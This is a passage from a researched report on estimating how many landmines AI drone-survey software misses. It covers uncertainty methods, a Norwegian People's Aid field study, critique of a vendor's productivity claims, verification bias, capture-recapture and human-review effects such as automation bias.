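Dropout ignores a random selection of a network's units for each training image, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off before they use the network. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, with different units ignored each time. They take the average score as the answer and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) as the uncertainty.

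For example, five runs might give scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92 for "mine". The average is 0.94 and the variance is 0.0002. Scores of 0.95, 0.40, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.70 have an average of 0.64 and a variance of 0.063, about 300 times as large.

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, used MC dropout to measure a network's uncertainty on a public collection of simulated ordnance images. The network sorted pictures of single objects into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, with 100 runs per picture. It classified all 248 clean test pictures correctly, so the researchers couldn't check whether its uncertainty would have been higher when it misclassified a clean picture.

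They misled the network with tiny changes to a picture of a grenade, calculated to cause mistakes but hardly noticeable to people. They also looked at noisy pictures from the training set.

| Picture | Answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean grenade | Correct | 0.222 |
| Grenade, first type of attack, three strengths | Wrong | 0.278, 0.434, 0.555 |
| Grenade, second type of attack, two strengths | Wrong | 2.454, 5.614 |
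| Noisy training picture | Correct | 0.839 |

The values above 0.25 cannot be variances of probabilities, so they probably refer to the network's raw scores. The uncertainty rose with the strength of each attack, but no single threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones. An operator who checked everything above 0.25 would catch all five mistakes and also check the noisy picture, which the network got right. At a threshold of 0.6, the operator would miss three of the mistakes and still check the noisy picture. Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and want to set thresholds with real-world data.

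### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, which needs labelled pictures that the developers didn't use for training.

Suppose there are 99 of these calibration pictures and the user wants 90% coverage, meaning the set should include the right label at least nine times in ten. For each picture, the software calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the limit. If the limit is 0.7, the set for a new picture contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For an object that the network rates as 55% mine, 35% tin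 can and 10% stone, the set is "mine or tin can".

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new picture in among the calibration pictures wouldn't change any probabilities. The new picture's error score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a poor network, although its sets will be larger.

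A new site breaks the assumption. If the mines there are harder to recognise, their error scores will tend to be higher, and more than a tenth may exceed the limit. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study on COVID-19, reports coverage of 84% to 100% on validation data, close to the 90% target, but 12% to 100% on later test data.

Even where the assumption holds, the coverage guarantee is only an average across all objects. If nine tenths of the objects are anti-tank mines and the rest antipersonnel mines, a system can reach 90% coverage while failing on every antipersonnel mine. Developers can calibrate the system separately for each group, but they then need enough labelled examples of each.

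Researchers have found ways to weaken the exchangeability assumption. Under one 2023 result, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the distributions of error scores at two sites is 0.05, coverage of 90% can't fall below 85%. But an operator arriving at a new site doesn't know this distance.

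In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) take unlabelled pictures from the new site and give them labels based on the network's own predictions. They derive a lower limit on coverage when the shift is limited. Their method reduces the loss of coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

Zhou and colleagues make no assumption about the kind of shift, but they need a small labelled sample from the new population. They use part of the sample to train an "audit" model that predicts where the old network is likely to be wrong, and they use the rest for calibration. Because the calibration data come from the new population, the average guarantee applies there. For mine detection, someone would have to place or find mines at the new site to provide those labels.

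### Mines that the detector does not mark

Monte Carlo dropout and conformal label sets can measure uncertainty only for objects that the detector has marked. If a detector draws boxes around 80 of 100 mines and flags 15 of those boxes as uncertain, a reviewer who checks all 15 perfectly would still miss the 20 mines without boxes.

Developers can count missed objects by calibrating the alarm threshold itself. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, run the detector on n images with known objects and calculate R, the average share of objects missed per image, for each threshold. If α is the permitted miss rate, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

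nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

On new images from the same distribution, the expected share of missed objects is then at most α. Setting α to 0.4% requires at least 249 calibration images, even if the detector misses nothing in them. The classical test described earlier needs 748 targets because it provides 95% confidence in the particular detector, whereas this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets.

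The method can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied it to road images with a permitted miss rate of 20%. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Recalibrating with night images brought the rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Lowering the threshold also can't recover an object for which the detector produces no candidate. If the calibration images contain many such objects, no threshold will meet the limit, and the developer at least learns that the detector is inadequate.

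A monitor that assesses the whole scene can raise an alarm even if the detector has marked nothing. Some monitors measure how unfamiliar a picture is, for example by its distance from the most similar training pictures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three such monitors with a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. In the photographs that the monitors accepted, the detector still found only 65.1–65.5%. It was evidently missing many people in scenes that looked familiar.

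Zimmermann and colleagues got better results by training a monitor on photographs in which the detector had missed someone and photographs in which it hadn't. Recall in the photographs the monitor accepted rose to 84.5%. In six unfamiliar kinds of picture, from cartoons to bad weather, it rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. (The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which contradicts its results.) These figures leave out the rejected pictures, which someone would have to search in another way. *LFA* (2026) also trained a monitor to flag any picture with even one missed object, because average scores can hide individual misses.

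A monitor that flags unfamiliar data is of limited use if it flags everything. In the COVID-19 case study, two methods for detecting distribution shift raised an alarm for every task, including those where coverage had not degraded. Operators of a mine-detection drone would need to know which alarms mean the detector is likely to miss mines. With a reliable monitor, they could record a strip of tall grass as unassessed instead of free of mines.

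Training such a monitor requires examples of missed mines, which come from the same scarce ground truth needed to test the detector. No monitor can reveal a buried mine that leaves no trace in the image.

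## How can misses be counted in real minefields?

Norwegian People's Aid has used SpotlightAI in its Ukrainian surveys since December 2023. The software marks ordnance visible on the surface in drone images. By October 2025 the charity had processed more than a million images, and its reviewers had confirmed 17,625 of the objects the software reported. *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, Kyaw Lin Htut's evaluation for the charity, found signs that the software made surveys more efficient and more accurate. But it did not count the mines the software missed, so it gives no estimate of recall.

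### The Norwegian People's Aid study

The first part of the study compared the charity's monthly survey results from November 2023 to February 2025 with its use of the software. In the year after staff finished training, teams used SpotlightAI at 13.4% of the sites they surveyed. Those sites contained 76.4% of the land the charity recorded as confirmed hazardous area.

This imbalance may only reflect where teams chose to use the software. If they used it mainly where residents had already reported mines, those sites would contain most of the hazardous land however well the software worked. The records may also count some land twice, because clearance teams sometimes rescan a known minefield before starting work. In September 2024 the area attributed to SpotlightAI was larger than the total hazardous area that the charity's surveyors identified that month. Nobody recorded working hours during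 this period, so the comparison can't show whether surveys became faster.

The second part compared two survey teams from 1 August to 8 September 2025. Both flew drones, but one had SpotlightAI and the other searched its images by eye. The charity assigned each team different villages at random.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
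| Person-hours analysing images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Sites assigned | 11 | 4 |
| Land assigned | 109 ha | 80 ha |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2, totalling 1.87 ha | 2, totalling 3.91 ha |
| Share of assigned land confirmed as hazardous | 1.71% | 4.88% |
| Ordnance found on disposal callouts | 23 items on 13 callouts | 31 items on 4 callouts |

The team with AI confirmed 120 m² of hazardous land per person-hour, against 58 m² for the other team. The time per hazardous area was almost the same, 163 person-hours against 162, and Kyaw Lin Htut concludes that the software didn't make surveys faster. The team with AI also flew for twice as long, so it may have found more hazardous land because it took more pictures. But it analysed the pictures from those longer flights in about the same time, which suggests the software speeds up that step.

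Kyaw Lin Htut acknowledges that the study doesn't establish cause and effect, that the teams never surveyed the same village, and that future studies need larger samples. With only two hazardous areas per team, one large minefield could account for the whole difference.

The study measures accuracy by the share of assigned land that a team confirmed as hazardous. This share was 4.88% for the team with AI and 1.71% for the other team, so by this measure the team with AI was 2.85 times as accurate. But the share also depends on how much of the land was hazardous. If 10% of the AI team's land was hazardous and only 1.71% of the other team's was, the AI team could have missed about half the hazardous land and still scored higher than a team that found all of it.

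A team could also raise its score by drawing a larger boundary around the same mines. Kyaw Lin Htut writes elsewhere in the report that accurate surveys produce "tighter" areas, so the measure rewards the opposite of what the charity wants. A larger hazardous area also doesn't necessarily contain more mines. GICHD (2011) cites a study of 15 clearance programmes in which only 2% of the 292 km² of physically cleared land had been contaminated.

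### The 800% and 550% claims

Safe Pro Group, whose subsidiary makes SpotlightAI, announced preliminary results with the charity on 4 November 2025. The announcement, *Safe Pro's Artificial Intelligence Delivers 800+% Productivity Surge in Ukraine Demining Surveys*, calls the research independent in its headline, although the subsidiary's co-founder Jasper Baur helped present it and the company supplied the usage data. It refers to about 200 hectares of survey data, close to the 189 hectares in the two-team trial. The right-hand column of this table gives the nearest results from the later report, some calculated from its figures.

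| Announced gain with AI | Nearest result in the later report |
|---|---|
| 850% more confirmed hazardous area per hour per team | 108% more per person-hour |
| 550% more potentially hazardous items per hour per team | 34% more per person-hour |
| 570% more effective at defining hazardous areas over 12 months | 76.4% of hazardous land from 13.4% of sites, a ratio of 5.7 |
| 300% faster survey | 27% less assigned land covered per person-hour |
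| Labour cost per hectare cut by roughly 50% | 52% fewer person-hours per hectare confirmed as hazardous, but 37% more per hectare assigned |

The 570% and 50% figures can be traced to the later report, although a ratio of 5.7 means 470% more, not 570% more. The 850% and 550% figures don't appear in it, and the company doesn't explain how it calculated them. Its announcement also describes the 550% as a gain "per hectare" in one place and per hour in another. Euromaidan Press repeated the per-hectare figure. In the trial, the team with AI found 84% more items per hectare of assigned land.

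James Madison University's *Amazon Web Services Publishes SafePro Case Study for AI* (2024) mentions an earlier case study. According to its title, the software cut the charity's survey times by 90%. In the 2025 trial, the team without AI spent only 14% of its hours analysing images, so even instant analysis couldn't have saved much more than that. None of these figures measures the share of mines that the software found.

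### Clearing the ground after an AI survey

The most direct way to count misses is to clear a surveyed area completely and compare every mine found with the software's earlier reports. Suppose deminers find 60 mines, 40 of them on the surface, and the software had reported 30 of those 40 and none of the buried ones. Its recall would be 75% for surface mines and 50% for all mines. The team should save an unalterable copy of the software's reports before clearance, and deminers should not see them, so that they don't search the marked spots more carefully.

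Norwegian People's Aid already has some of the data needed to count misses. By 31 March 2026 it had released nearly 24 km² of hazardous land in Ukraine and removed nearly 1,300 mines and more than 2,100 other explosive items. Where SpotlightAI scanned the land first, staff could check whether the software had flagged each item that deminers later removed.

Deminers normally clear only land where a survey found a hazard. Suppose one field has ten mines, of which the software detects eight, and another has two, both of which it misses. If the authorities clear the first field and cancel the second, recall calculated from clearance records will be 80%, but the true figure is 67% (eight out of twelve). A fair count has to include some of the land that the software helped to cancel.

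Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how far such verification bias can inflate recall. In their invented example, 500 people are screened for cancer and 115 have a biopsy to settle the diagnosis.

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
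| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the people with normal scans, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction is very sensitive to chance. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. The correction also assumes that, among people with the same scan result, the choice of whom to examine had nothing to do with who had cancer. If deminers check unmarked ground only where it is bare and easy to search, they will underestimate the misses in tall grass.

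### Inspecting samples of cleared land

Some national authorities already search samples of cleared land again to check the clearance teams' work. GICHD's *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012) examined six countries that did so. In 2010, inspectors in five of the countries searched 7.1 km² of cleared land again, at an estimated cost of $5.9 million. GICHD puts the number of missed mines found at close to six, but that includes two objects from the sixth country that were not mines. Without them, the total is about 3.7, which includes some yearly averages.

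GICHD concludes that clearance was generally very good and that inspection added little confidence for its cost. The figures give this some support. At the 2025 worldwide average of one mine per 1,400 m², 7.1 km² would have held about 5,000 mines before clearance, so 3.7 missed mines would be fewer than one in a thousand. Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson (2018) also found in *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* that sampling adds little confidence that an area is free of explosives, and argued that money might be better spent on uncleared land.

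However, other records from two of the countries are less reassuring. In one, people found 58 missed mines and other munitions between 1998 and 2010 on land already handed over to its users as cleared. Inspectors there had found eight since 2004. In the other, unofficial reports listed 83 such finds in 2010. That year, inspectors searched about 1% of the cleared land and recorded two serious failures, which may not have been mines.

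A small sample will usually miss a single mine. In GICHD's example, inspectors search 339 m² of a 1,350 m² plot. If one missed mine remains, they have a 25% chance of searching the spot where it lies. If ten remain, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 94%. Inspection can therefore reveal that a team works badly, but it can't show that a particular field is safe.

The international standard of the time also set a loose limit. Its sampling plans allowed up to 0.35% of square metres to be defective, or 35 per hectare. If each defective square metre held one mine, the density would be about five times what deminers found worldwide in 2025 before clearance.

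GICHD excludes land cancelled after non-technical survey from these inspections, so they can't reveal mines that an AI system missed there.

### Random checks and prediction-powered inference

Misses are so sparse that simple random checks are inefficient. In the invented survey from the first section, the software reported 80 of 100 mines, a recall of 80%, and left 20 in 139,200 unmarked squares. Suppose deminers check every report and a random 1% of the unmarked squares. They have an 82% chance of finding none of the missed mines, which would lead them to estimate recall at 100%. If they find one, they will estimate that the software missed 100 mines and that its recall is 44%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, they would need to search about 14% of the unmarked ground, or 1.9 hectares.

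Inspectors can improve their chances of finding misses by checking more squares where misses are likely, as long as they choose the squares at random and record each square's probability of being chosen. If they check one in ten squares in tall grass and one in a hundred on bare soil, a missed mine found in the grass counts as ten in the estimated total, and one found on bare soil counts as a hundred. GICHD recommends focusing inspections on risky ground, while the standard it reviewed contained a warning that targeting introduces bias. Recording the probabilities resolves most of this conflict because inspectors can use them to correct for the uneven sampling.

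Prediction-powered inference corrects the software's output for a large area much as the paired trials in the previous section corrected simulator results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the software's predictions and correct it by the average error in a small checked sample:

corrected average = average prediction on unchecked plots − average of (prediction − truth) on checked plots

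Suppose a drone surveys 1,100 plots, and deminers completely clear 100 of them, chosen at random. On those 100 plots the software reported 28 mines and the deminers found 36, so it undercounted by an average of 0.08 mines per plot. On the other 1,000 plots it reported 300 mines, so the corrected estimate for those plots is 300 + (0.08 × 1,000) = 380.

The 95% interval depends on how much the counts and errors vary between plots. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for the true number of mines per plot, 0.7 for the software's count and 0.4 for its error, the interval runs from about 290 to 470 mines. The cleared plots alone would give an estimate of 360, with a wider interval of about 200 to 520. The method improves precision only when the software's counts follow the true counts reasonably closely.

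False alarms and misses partly cancel in this calculation, so 380 alone isn't enough to estimate recall. If deminers check all 300 reports and find that 250 are mines, about 130 mines are still missing and recall is about 66%. At the two ends of the interval, recall would be 86% and 53%. The estimate also doesn't show where the missing mines are.

The correction works even if the software is biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on the predictions. If the weight is chosen well, the estimate is no less precise than one based on the checked sample alone. But the basic method requires that the checked plots be a random sample of the land in question and that the developers did not train the software on them. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) uses a related correction to count rooftop solar panels in aerial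 images. Checking a plot for mines is far more dangerous and expensive than checking a roof, so a demining programme will have a smaller checked sample.

### Hidden test items

Companies that clear old munitions from military land in the United States test their detectors during the work. An inspector hides inert objects, called blind seeds, in the area a team is about to search. Unlike a trial on a test range, this tests the team on the site's actual scrap, soil and vegetation. According to ITRC's *QC and Documentation*, guidance for regulators, a missed seed should lead to an investigation of the cause and a correction.

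The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Military Munitions Support Services* describes two sets of seeds. Contractors plant one set to test the depth at which their instruments work, and the government or an independent company plants the other. Cheryl Webster's *QA Seeding Template and Seeding MATOC* recommends five or six government seeds a day for each operator with a hand-held detector, and one to three for each digital instrument. The contractor's quality manager knows where the contractor's seeds are, but only the government or its agent knows where the second set is.

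ITRC's *Acquiring Geophysical Data* gives the example of requiring teams to detect 100% of the seeds. With three seeds a day, a system that finds 90% of them has a 21% chance of going five days without a miss. At that pace, testing on the 748 seeds needed to support a detection rate of 99.6% would take about 250 working days.

The Corps and Webster both say that the government's seeds go in places where they are relatively easy to detect. A perfect score on these seeds shows that the equipment worked and the team covered the ground, but gives little evidence about mines under thick grass. Placing seeds in a live minefield is also dangerous. Inspectors could drop surface replicas from a drone or place them from safe lanes, but they would have to record every position so that nobody later mistakes a replica for a live mine. Neither method would put replicas at the depths or under the vegetation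 where real mines are hardest to find.

### Estimating misses from two searches

Two independent searches can provide an estimate of the misses without anyone knowing the true number of mines. Suppose the first search finds 40 mines, the second finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second search found 28 of the 40 mines known from the first, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the mines, its 35 finds imply a total of 50:

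total ≈ 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together the searches found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different mines, leaving about three that neither found. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an estimate of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896.

For small numbers Webster and Kemp derive a better formula, which adds one to the number of mines that only one search found:

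missed by both ≈ (12 + 1) × (7 + 1) / 28 = 3.7

The standard deviation is about 2.7, so the data are consistent with anywhere from zero to eight or nine missed mines. Every listed object must be a confirmed mine, because if both searches report the same tin can, the overlap is too large and the estimate of misses too low. Position errors can have the opposite effect. If the team fails to recognise that each of three pairs of reports refers to a single mine, the overlap falls to 25 and the simple formula gives six missed mines instead of three.

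The method assumes that all mines are equally easy to find and that one search has no effect on the other. If both searches tend to miss the same mines, the result can be far too optimistic. Suppose a field holds 50 mines in the open, of which each search finds 90%, and 50 under thick grass, of which each finds 10%. Each search finds about 50 mines, and about 41 of these are found by both. Together the searches find 59 mines, and the formula estimates a total of 61, which would leave only two missing instead of the actual 41.

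Separate estimates for open ground and thick grass would correct this example, but the estimate for the grass would be based on few finds. If neither search can detect buried plastic mines, no calculation from their lists will reveal them. Webster and Kemp therefore recommend treating the result as a lower limit when some items are harder to find. But the estimate can be too high if the searches specialise in different targets, because few mines will then be on both lists. This can happen when a camera finds surface mines and a magnetometer finds buried ones.

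### Accident records and cancers found between screenings

Accidents on released land reveal some misses, but GICHD's 2012 review found very limited official figures on them. Even good records would need careful interpretation, because the number of accidents depends on how people use the land. Suppose 100 missed mines remain, each has a 2% chance of injuring someone in a given year, and the authorities learn of half the accidents. They would record one accident a year on average, but would have a 13% chance of recording none in two years. Mines that farmers or builders find without an explosion are also valuable evidence, and authorities should record them in the same database as accidents.

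Misses are easier to discover in cancer screening, because many missed tumours grow and cause symptoms within a few years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan.

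The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance, but doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Calculated from the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the gain in recall therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might have caused symptoms only after the two years of follow-up, or never.

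Follow-up takes effort even in medicine. Only seven of the 13 studies in a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, had linked women with negative screenings to a cancer registry. A missed mine is harder to discover than a missed cancer because it doesn't grow or cause symptoms, and nobody schedules a second search of the field two years later. A demining authority could copy part of the Swedish design by randomly assigning many sites to survey with or without AI, clearing a random sample of the land in both groups, and recording every later find.

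Stored images can help to explain those finds. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's software analysed 115,973 old British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up and detected 25% of the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. Similarly, if a farmer later finds a mine on cancelled land, investigators could look for it in the original drone images. If the mine is visible, the software or its reviewer missed it. Otherwise, the camera may have been unable to record it, or someone may have laid it after the flight.

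## Does a second sensor or a human reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A team that doubts its detector can add a second check, such as another sensor, another program or a person who looks at the images. If each check misses 10% of the targets, the pair would miss only 1% (10% of 10%) if their errors were independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. The errors usually aren't independent, because some targets are hard for every check to find. For example, a mine under thick grass is hard for any camera, program or person to find.

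### Why misses coincide

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this helps less than expected. In their model, every input has a difficulty, which is the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on an input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. The average over all inputs is

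chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

Multiplying two systems' failure rates correctly predicts how often both will fail only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the systems fail together more often than this predicts, even if the teams that built them never communicated.

In this invented example, half the mines in a field are easy to find and half are hard. Among mines of the same kind, the checks err independently of each other.

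| | Easy mines | Hard mines | All mines | Multiplication predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check misses | 2% | 40% | 21% | |
| Two checks both miss | 0.04% | 16% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Three checks all miss | 0.0008% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 0.9% |

About 95% of the mines that the first check misses are hard to detect. The second check therefore misses 38% of the mines that the first one missed, compared with 21% of all mines.

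In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an AI model on 114,229 old screening mammograms that radiologists had read without it. Of the 864 cancers diagnosed within a year, the AI missed 223 at one threshold and the radiologists missed 148. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 38 of the same cancers, but they missed 82. The radiologists missed 37% of the cancers that the AI missed and 10% of the others. Some of the 82 may have been invisible on the mammograms, in which case no second reading could have found them.

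*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (2020)* reports that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have repeatedly found that separately written programs do not fail independently. Using similar methods may make this dependence stronger. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 language models and found that those that produced their outputs in the same way tended to make the same mistakes.

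Detectors with quite different designs can fail together. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on aerial photographs of people, altered to imitate bad conditions. When they cut the light to about a twentieth of the original, roughly a dim dusk, none of the three found anyone in either of two test collections, so running all three together would not have helped. In 300 real drone photographs taken at night, detection software found 2 of 759 people.

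### When different sensors do better

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are hard for every program. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) explains that Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to methods for which different inputs are hard. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, so two such methods can do better than independent ones.

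Suppose half the mines are plastic ones on the surface and half are metal ones hidden by grass. A camera misses 2% of the plastic mines and 40% of the metal ones, while a magnetometer misses 40% of the plastic mines and 2% of the metal ones. Each sensor misses 21% overall, as in the table, but together they miss only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8% of the mines. If a tenth of the mines were instead buried plastic ones that neither sensor can detect, the pair would miss 10.7%.

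Thermal and colour cameras can complement each other, though neither can see a person under concrete. A thermal camera works in the dark, but Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* that on hot summer days the ground can be as warm as a human body or warmer. In daylight, a colour camera may then be the better sensor.

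The benefit also depends on how the team combines the reports. To miss only 0.8% of the mines, the team has to investigate every place that either sensor reports, including the false alarms of both. If it investigates only places that both report, it will miss 41% of the mines. Under majority voting, the rule that Eckhardt and Lee studied, at least two of the three checks in the table have to report a mine, and the team misses 17.7%, which is not much better than with one check alone.

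### What a reviewer gets to see

A reviewer who checks only what the software marked can reject false alarms but can't find what it missed. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system of this kind. When a neural network is confident enough that an image shows a victim, the drone stops and alerts the operator, who has to approve the suspected target. A reviewer who searches every image from scratch can also find victims the network scored too low, but needs far more time.

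The figures below compare these arrangements. They are calculated from Bernstein and colleagues' mammography counts, assuming that radiologists would judge each image the same way in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Cancers found, of 864 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 641 (74%) | 28,368 |
| Radiologist reads every image | 716 (83%) | 9,176 |
| Radiologist reads only images the AI flagged | 575 (67%) | 3,373 |
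| AI and radiologist both read every image, and either can raise an alarm | 782 (91%) | 34,171 |

Reading only the flagged images would have cut the radiologists' work by 75% and removed most false alarms, but it would have lost 141 cancers that they had found. Radiologists might search more carefully when a larger share of their images contains cancer. Even if they had found 30% of the cancers they had originally missed in the flagged images, the net loss would have been 121. A more cautious threshold would have cut their work by 36% and lost 30 cancers, not counting any extra cancers found by searching more carefully.

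A second reader who sees the first reader's marks can in principle catch misses as well as remove false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read the mammograms of 220 women, with marks from either an AI system or another radiologist. They could accept, dismiss or add marks. They removed 193 of 394 false alarms and caught 20 of 52 misses, but they also dismissed 13 of 316 correct finds, for a net gain of seven finds in 1,760 readings, each of one breast.

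The second reading helped less when the AI had gone first. Human first readers found 84.3% of the cancers on average, which rose to 90.7% after a second reading. The AI found 83.6%, which rose to 85.2% after a second reading. The sample contained 95 cancers, far more than in ordinary screening, so these radiologists also had more reason to expect a cancer.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

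Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases contained cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases contained cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists and the rest by at least one, so the missed cancers were visible. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients.

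Trials with many targets can therefore make human reviewers look better than they will be in the field. Büttner and colleagues asked ten people to search thermal drone images for up to ten seconds each. All ten did better than the best detector, and the five with rescue experience did only slightly better than the five without. But the dataset averaged more than one person per image, whereas most images from a real search show nobody. The scoring may also have favoured the humans, because their boxes counted as hits if they overlapped the labelled box by more than 10%, while the standard score for the detector requires 50%.

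### How the software's output affects the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

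| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were staged and wrong unusually often, so these figures can't predict the error rate with a real product, but they do show that even very experienced readers can follow bad advice. In a smaller test with nine readers, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found an effect only among the less experienced. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

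A reviewer may also treat the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is there. *MDEF-AI* (2026) calls this "AI Omission Trust" and proposes that it grows as clinicians trust a system more. The paper does not measure this hypothesized effect, but it is a serious risk for drone surveys, where the software leaves most images unmarked.

People can also ignore a machine's correct alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the calls it flagged either to show the alert or to suppress it. After they excluded false alarms and some other calls, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests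 remained.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the software's alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, while the software flagged the calls after about 1.4 minutes on average. If dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would also have recognised the 22 arrests missed in the group with alerts.

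Dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, since only 17.8% were correct. Yet acting on all of them would have increased emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. The trial also doesn't prove that the alerts are useless, because by the usual approximation its results are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8 in the share of cardiac arrests recognised. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point gain, but a gain that large was impossible because dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of arrests without help.

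The software in the trial failed to flag 15% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests. Because the researchers randomised only flagged calls, they couldn't test whether dispatchers became less vigilant when no alert appeared.

### Organising the review

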